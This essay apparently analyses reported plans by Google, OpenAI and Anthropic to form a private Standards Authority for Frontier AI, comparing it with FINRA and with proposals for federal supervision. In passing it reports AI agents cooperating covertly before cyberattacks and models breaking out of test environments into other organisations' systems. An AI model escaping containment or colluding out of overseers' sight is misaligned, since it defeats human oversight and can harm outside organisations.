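Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning to set up their own body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to write safety standards without government oversight. This is almost the opposite of the European procedure. As recently as June 2026, all three companies wanted a federal agency to have a central role.

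### How a federal plan became a private one

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, told agencies to design a voluntary system for examining the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the system covers, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyber-attacks. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order does not authorize compulsory licensing.

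Even this modest system had a difficult start. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May. In August the administration announced its framework for evaluating models but decided not to publish it, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

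Developers had another reason to want clearer rules. After the government suspended Anthropic's most powerful models in June, the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow.

All three companies published proposals that month. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) suggests a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO), which the industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. Before releasing a substantially new model, a developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework. Outside auditors would check this once a year and report to the FARO in confidence. Once the FARO had its own standards, the audits could test compliance with those. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI's blueprint called for strengthening CAISI and replacing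 state AI laws with a federal version of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an agency like the aviation regulator, with the power to block unsafe models.

On 14 July the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, published a personal essay that drew much more attention. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a federally overseen standards body like FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

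The essay says only that the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis described a board with an independent majority. He hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year.

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that would put the new body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

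The White House then drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but never issued it. The most detailed account is 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which summarizes reporting by The Information, a technology news site. According to this account, the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. The White House reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

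### What is known about the plan

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Almost everything else about the authority, including its name, its tasks and the decision to go ahead without government oversight, comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Its report, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, gave the launch date as the end of 2026 or early 2027. Stan (2026) repeated the report in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* but noted that her publication had not verified it.

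By early December 2026 the companies had apparently not announced a launch, but the reported deadline had not passed, so they may still plan one. They had not named a chief executive either, though 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that they had approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June. 李 lists other people under discussion for senior posts, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but adds that the working group had not yet contacted all of them.

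The authority would reportedly have four main tasks:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a model's release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- setting qualifications for independent auditors

The third could make those promises easier to check. In 2023, for example, developers promised the White House that they would test their models with outside help. The authority could require developers to give two qualified outside teams the final version for at least 20 working days and to publish the teams' names, which an auditor could check in an afternoon.

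Setting qualifications for auditors could also be useful, because almost no developer has had a truly independent review of its safety tests. But an auditor who needed the authority's certificate might hesitate to criticize one of its founders. The authority would also have to fit in with Appia, which OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes as an effort to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can apply.

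The working group had not settled whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members doubted that it had the resources for all the tests that frontier models now need. Their doubts were reasonable, because the centre's $10 million budget is tiny for this purpose and its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Some members wanted to add to CAISI's tests rather than replace them, but had not worked out how to divide the work.

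It was also unclear who could join and which models the standards would cover. The first round of evaluations would probably not include Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. The standards could apply to them later if their models crossed a capability threshold. The authority would set that threshold, so its founders could help decide when their competitors had to comply.

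A company could therefore face several definitions of a frontier model. The NSA has a classified one, California and the EU each base theirs on a count of computing operations, and the authority would use its own benchmarks. If the NSA considered a model dangerous and the authority exempted it, the developer might have to deal separately with the government's classified test and the industry's public one.

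### How FINRA controls its members

FINRA is a private organisation, but US brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join it. If its examiners find that a firm has overcharged clients, the firm can settle, or contest the charge before a FINRA panel. If it loses, it can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. It cannot avoid the penalty by resigning from FINRA, because it would then have to stop dealing with the public.

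The SEC also controls FINRA's rules. Members and staff help develop a rule, the board approves it, and FINRA generally needs the SEC's approval before the rule takes effect. Thomas, whose design for an AI version appeared in July, notes that the SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" existing rules. The SEC rarely does this, but the possibility gives FINRA a reason to consider what the SEC would accept.

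FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors. A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must have a current or recent association with one. If the industry governors all voted together, they would need only two public governors to win. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns of "composition drift", in which public governors' interests gradually change and the board loses its focus on the public.

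FINRA has many critics despite this supervision. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, complained that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. For example, if compliance costs $10 million a year and a firm is fined $12 million every three years, breaking the rules saves it $6 million a year. SLCG, a consultancy that advises securities litigation firms, found that FINRA labeled no firms "restricted" in the first year it could, although at least 13 appeared to deserve it. Such a consultancy has some interest in finding fault with brokers, but the number of labels is easy to check.

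### What the authority would lack without a supervisor

The comparison is necessarily between a working organisation, a fairly detailed proposal and a set of press reports.

| Feature | FINRA | Google's FARO | The authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Every developer of a frontier model | Undecided |
| Supervisor | SEC | A federal agency, such as the Commerce Department | None |
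| Board | 12 public and 10 industry governors | A mixture of independent and industry directors, in unstated proportions | Undecided |
| New rules | Generally need the SEC's approval | The agency has a veto | No outside approval |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Binding rules, but no details of penalties | Not set out |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | Not described | Not described |
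| Funding | Member firms | Industry | Not disclosed |

A member of the authority could probably resign whenever a rule became too expensive. In the three-firm example, complying left each firm $6 million a year worse off, so the threat of expulsion would make a firm comply only if expulsion cost it more than that. It might cost more if insurers or large customers insisted on membership. Otherwise the authority would have to rely on embarrassing members into compliance, as Responsible Care did.

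The founders could make up some of this by contract. Each member might deposit $50 million, which an arbitrator could award to the authority after a serious breach. If a firm thought it had a 20 percent chance of getting caught, its expected loss would be $10 million, enough to make it comply. But the firms would first have to agree to this, and courts might refuse to enforce a payment that looked like punishment rather than compensation. Someone would also have to bring the case against a founder that helps pay the authority's staff.

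A supervisor can also make a private body keep writing rules. Thomas expects a self-regulatory organisation without such pressure to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. Thomas would therefore let a federal agency request a rule on a given subject, set a deadline, and write its own rule if the organisation's answer was inadequate. The agency would have more power than the electricity regulator, which can demand a standard but cannot write one. Its power to write rules would also provide the fairly strict fallback that made firms concede in the bargaining example. The proposed authority would have no statute to satisfy and no agency to step in if its members could not agree.

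The absence of government may be most harmful in matters of national security. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that FINRA's examiners have never produced findings that were themselves valuable to national security. A test showing exactly how a model could help someone attack a power station might produce one. Google expected the FARO's employees to have security clearances, which the government grants. Without them, the authority could not use classified information about weapons or cyber-attacks in its tests, although it might still learn something very dangerous from a model. It would also be a tempting target for foreign spies if it had access to several companies' unreleased models.

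The proposed authority would also lack the power to compel access. Developers currently decide for each release what outsiders can examine, usually under a non-disclosure agreement. Membership rules could require access to every new model, including those used only internally, but a member that objected could leave. The AI Office in Brussels can demand access from developers regardless of membership.

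However, Thomas notes that any supervisor will follow the politics of the White House, because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. NIST's consortium has already had to drop subjects that a new administration disliked, whereas a private authority could keep working on them. Thomas proposes keeping a supervisor but giving the board members staggered terms of more than four years and letting only the board remove them.

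### Who should sit on the board and who should pay

Thomas proposes that the developers elect their governors together, instead of each company getting a seat, so that a single firm would find it harder to push through rules that hurt its competitors. Independent governors would outnumber the developers' governors by two or three. A new governor would need majority support from both groups, and the federal supervisor could reject the choice.

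This arrangement is meant to produce independent governors whom companies respect, but it also gives the industry a veto over the people who should restrain it. A developer could use that veto to keep out a capable critic. The risk seems tolerable if the supervisor can make its own rules when the board fails to act, and much greater if there is no supervisor.

The authority could adopt most of these arrangements without waiting for Congress. Its charter could require an independent majority and long terms, and could bar the founders from changing either without the independent governors' consent. It would matter a great deal who chose the first governors, because a formal majority of independent governors would be less reassuring if the three founders had chosen them all. Thomas suggests that a statute should name the first governors or set up a selection committee that includes civil society.

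A candidate's connections can also make independence hard to judge. 李 reports that the working group discussed Paul Christiano as a possible scientific adviser. Christiano advises CAISI and would bring unusual expertise, but he also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected to one of the founders. An adviser with such ties might be a good choice if the authority disclosed the ties and kept the adviser out of decisions about OpenAI.

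Industry funding presents a similar problem, although the case for it is strong. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. A hundred would cost about $100 million a year, ten times CAISI's budget. But if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic split that bill equally, any one of them could cut the authority's income by a third by leaving.

Thomas would replace members' contributions with a levy on companies that supply computing power. A levy of 0.05 percent on $200 billion of computing would raise the same $100 million, and no developer could withhold its share as a threat. A private authority could not impose such a levy, and the law creating the levy would need to count the computing that Google supplies to itself. Otherwise, Google could pay less than its rivals.

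The Council on Foreign Relations article goes further and would ban industry funding for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. It compares developers that fund their evaluators with banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies would instead pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons. This division seems better if someone else will pay for the standards. But Congress could leave the people writing them as short of money as CAISI is now, which is the problem Thomas is trying to avoid.

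### Whether other countries would accept its standards

Google's plan for countries to accept one another's approvals depends on agreements between governments, which a private authority with no federal backing cannot sign. Each foreign regulator would have to decide for itself whether the tests were good enough.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to let an American body with industry funding set international standards. On 22 September, two days before The Information described the new plan, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. They are unlikely to regard an organisation run by three US companies as international oversight.

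Kahn draws a more hopeful comparison with medicines, where many countries rely heavily on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions. Foreign officials can trust the FDA partly because drug companies do not run it. The proposed AI authority could earn some trust by publishing its methods and letting foreign safety institutes repeat its tests. Even then, foreign officials would probably use its work as technical evidence and make the final decision themselves, as the European AI Office can already do with industry best practice.

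Thomas would make foreign developers follow a US self-regulator's rules without giving them votes or board seats. This is common in other industries. For example, foreign companies list on American stock exchanges under rules they did not write. Congress would also be unlikely to let a Chinese firm examine an American model's hacking abilities. But excluding foreign companies would be harder to defend if the authority wanted the rest of the world to adopt its standards, rather than only setting rules for doing business in the United States. The authority could give them seats on committees that write unclassified test methods and keep the secret work separate.

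Some people at home may also doubt whether the authority covers the right dangers. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google's proposal helps decide what counts as an AI problem. The FARO would handle threats to national security and public safety, while existing laws, with some changes, would cover issues such as privacy and fraud. A narrow body can write more precise tests, and a committee responsible for both bioweapons and job losses might handle neither well. But the FARO's approval would then mean only that a model had passed certain safety tests, and developers would have to say so plainly.

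### The argument over who should write the rules

The companies' best argument is that their engineers know how these models fail and can change a test as soon as it stops working. Hassabis suggests revising evaluations perhaps every quarter, while formal standards bodies typically revise a standard every five years. The companies first proposed government oversight, and the White House reportedly told them to agree among themselves. Waiting for Congress would leave each company with only its own framework, and four leading developers have already weakened theirs.

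But the Frontier Model Forum has had the same expertise since 2023 and has yet to publish a testable requirement, because its least willing member has had no reason to accept one. The authority could do better, since its three founders may find it easier to agree than the Forum's six, and all three have recently called for some kind of slowdown. If its first standard requires at least one founder to change something expensive, the authority will have achieved something that the Forum has not.

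Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but asks who writes them and whose interests they protect. The Winnipeg Free Press article *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) reports his view that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be in charge.

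The founders could disadvantage competitors without secretly agreeing on prices. A safety standard could easily become expensive for small developers. A $10 million test would cost a developer with revenue of $50 billion 0.02 percent of its revenue, but it would cost one with revenue of $200 million 5 percent. The founders could also favour tests that suit their own models or certify only auditors who already work for them.

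Cohere competes with all three companies, so it has its own commercial interest in the dispute. Hassabis's proposal would exempt models below the frontier, including those from startups and universities, so Cohere might never have to take the expensive tests. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that two of the founders, Google and OpenAI, signed the same letter supporting open models as Cohere, though Anthropic did not.

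The exemption only partly answers Gomez's objection. Hassabis expects the "frontier" label to carry prestige, and a bank choosing between two models might prefer the one with the authority's approval even for routine work. An exempt developer could then lose customers without having failed any test. The founders could meet much of the objection by letting outsiders decide where the frontier begins, letting any developer take the tests at a price it could afford, and giving companies an independent appeal. Thomas would have the federal supervisor decide where the frontier begins, because members could otherwise set the boundary to suit themselves. Fair procedures would also reduce the authority's legal risk under competition law.

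Meta and Nvidia object from different positions, and perhaps for different reasons. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. Nvidia's Huang has called predictions of AI catastrophe irresponsible and "not grounded on science". Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so a slowdown could cost it a great deal, but Huang is right that some of the worst scenarios rest more on argument than on measurement. That uncertainty is a better reason to improve tests than to avoid them, especially after models broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems in the summer. In September, both companies also signed the White House's plan for independent audits, so they evidently don't reject every outside check.

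Developers of open models worry that a rule requiring constant monitoring could make open release impossible, because they cannot monitor or switch off every copy of a model once people have downloaded it. Testing before release is also more important for these models, since the developer cannot withdraw a dangerous one afterwards. Thomas would make the companies that deploy open models in the United States responsible for compliance. He would also keep a register of approved models that the government had tested at public expense, which would spare small developers the cost. This would do little to stop someone from running an unapproved model at home, as Thomas admits about foreign models.

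Others think a private body should not decide how much danger is acceptable. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would have a government regulator set minimum standards, using evidence from industry, government analysts and independent researchers. The standards could never fall below a level already set, and the government could use emergency powers, subject to quick court review, if a threat developed faster than the rules. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

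The principle behind this is persuasive. Engineers can estimate that a model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by 1 percentage point, but their expertise does not qualify them to decide whether the public should accept that increase in return for cheaper software. The people who would suffer from an attack should have some say, and they can at least vote for the officials who oversee a regulator.

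In practice, the present US government may not want the job. Trump has dismissed warnings about AI risks as "hoaxes", and the June order avoids compulsory approval. A weak federal limit could also be worse than a strict private one if it replaced stronger state laws. ARI's rule against lowering standards would help only after a government had set a good standard.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* suggests combining the two approaches by having governments accept the companies' offer to write common standards and then give those standards legal force. Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the European code, similarly wanted Hassabis's plan to include "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory rules, as well as independent audits. The authority's founders could put such a roadmap in its charter by promising to publish every test method that is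 safe to publish, support a law that makes the tests compulsory, and hand decisions about acceptable risk to a public regulator by a fixed date. These promises would not bind Congress, but they would make it harder for the companies to argue later that their own authority had made a law unnecessary.
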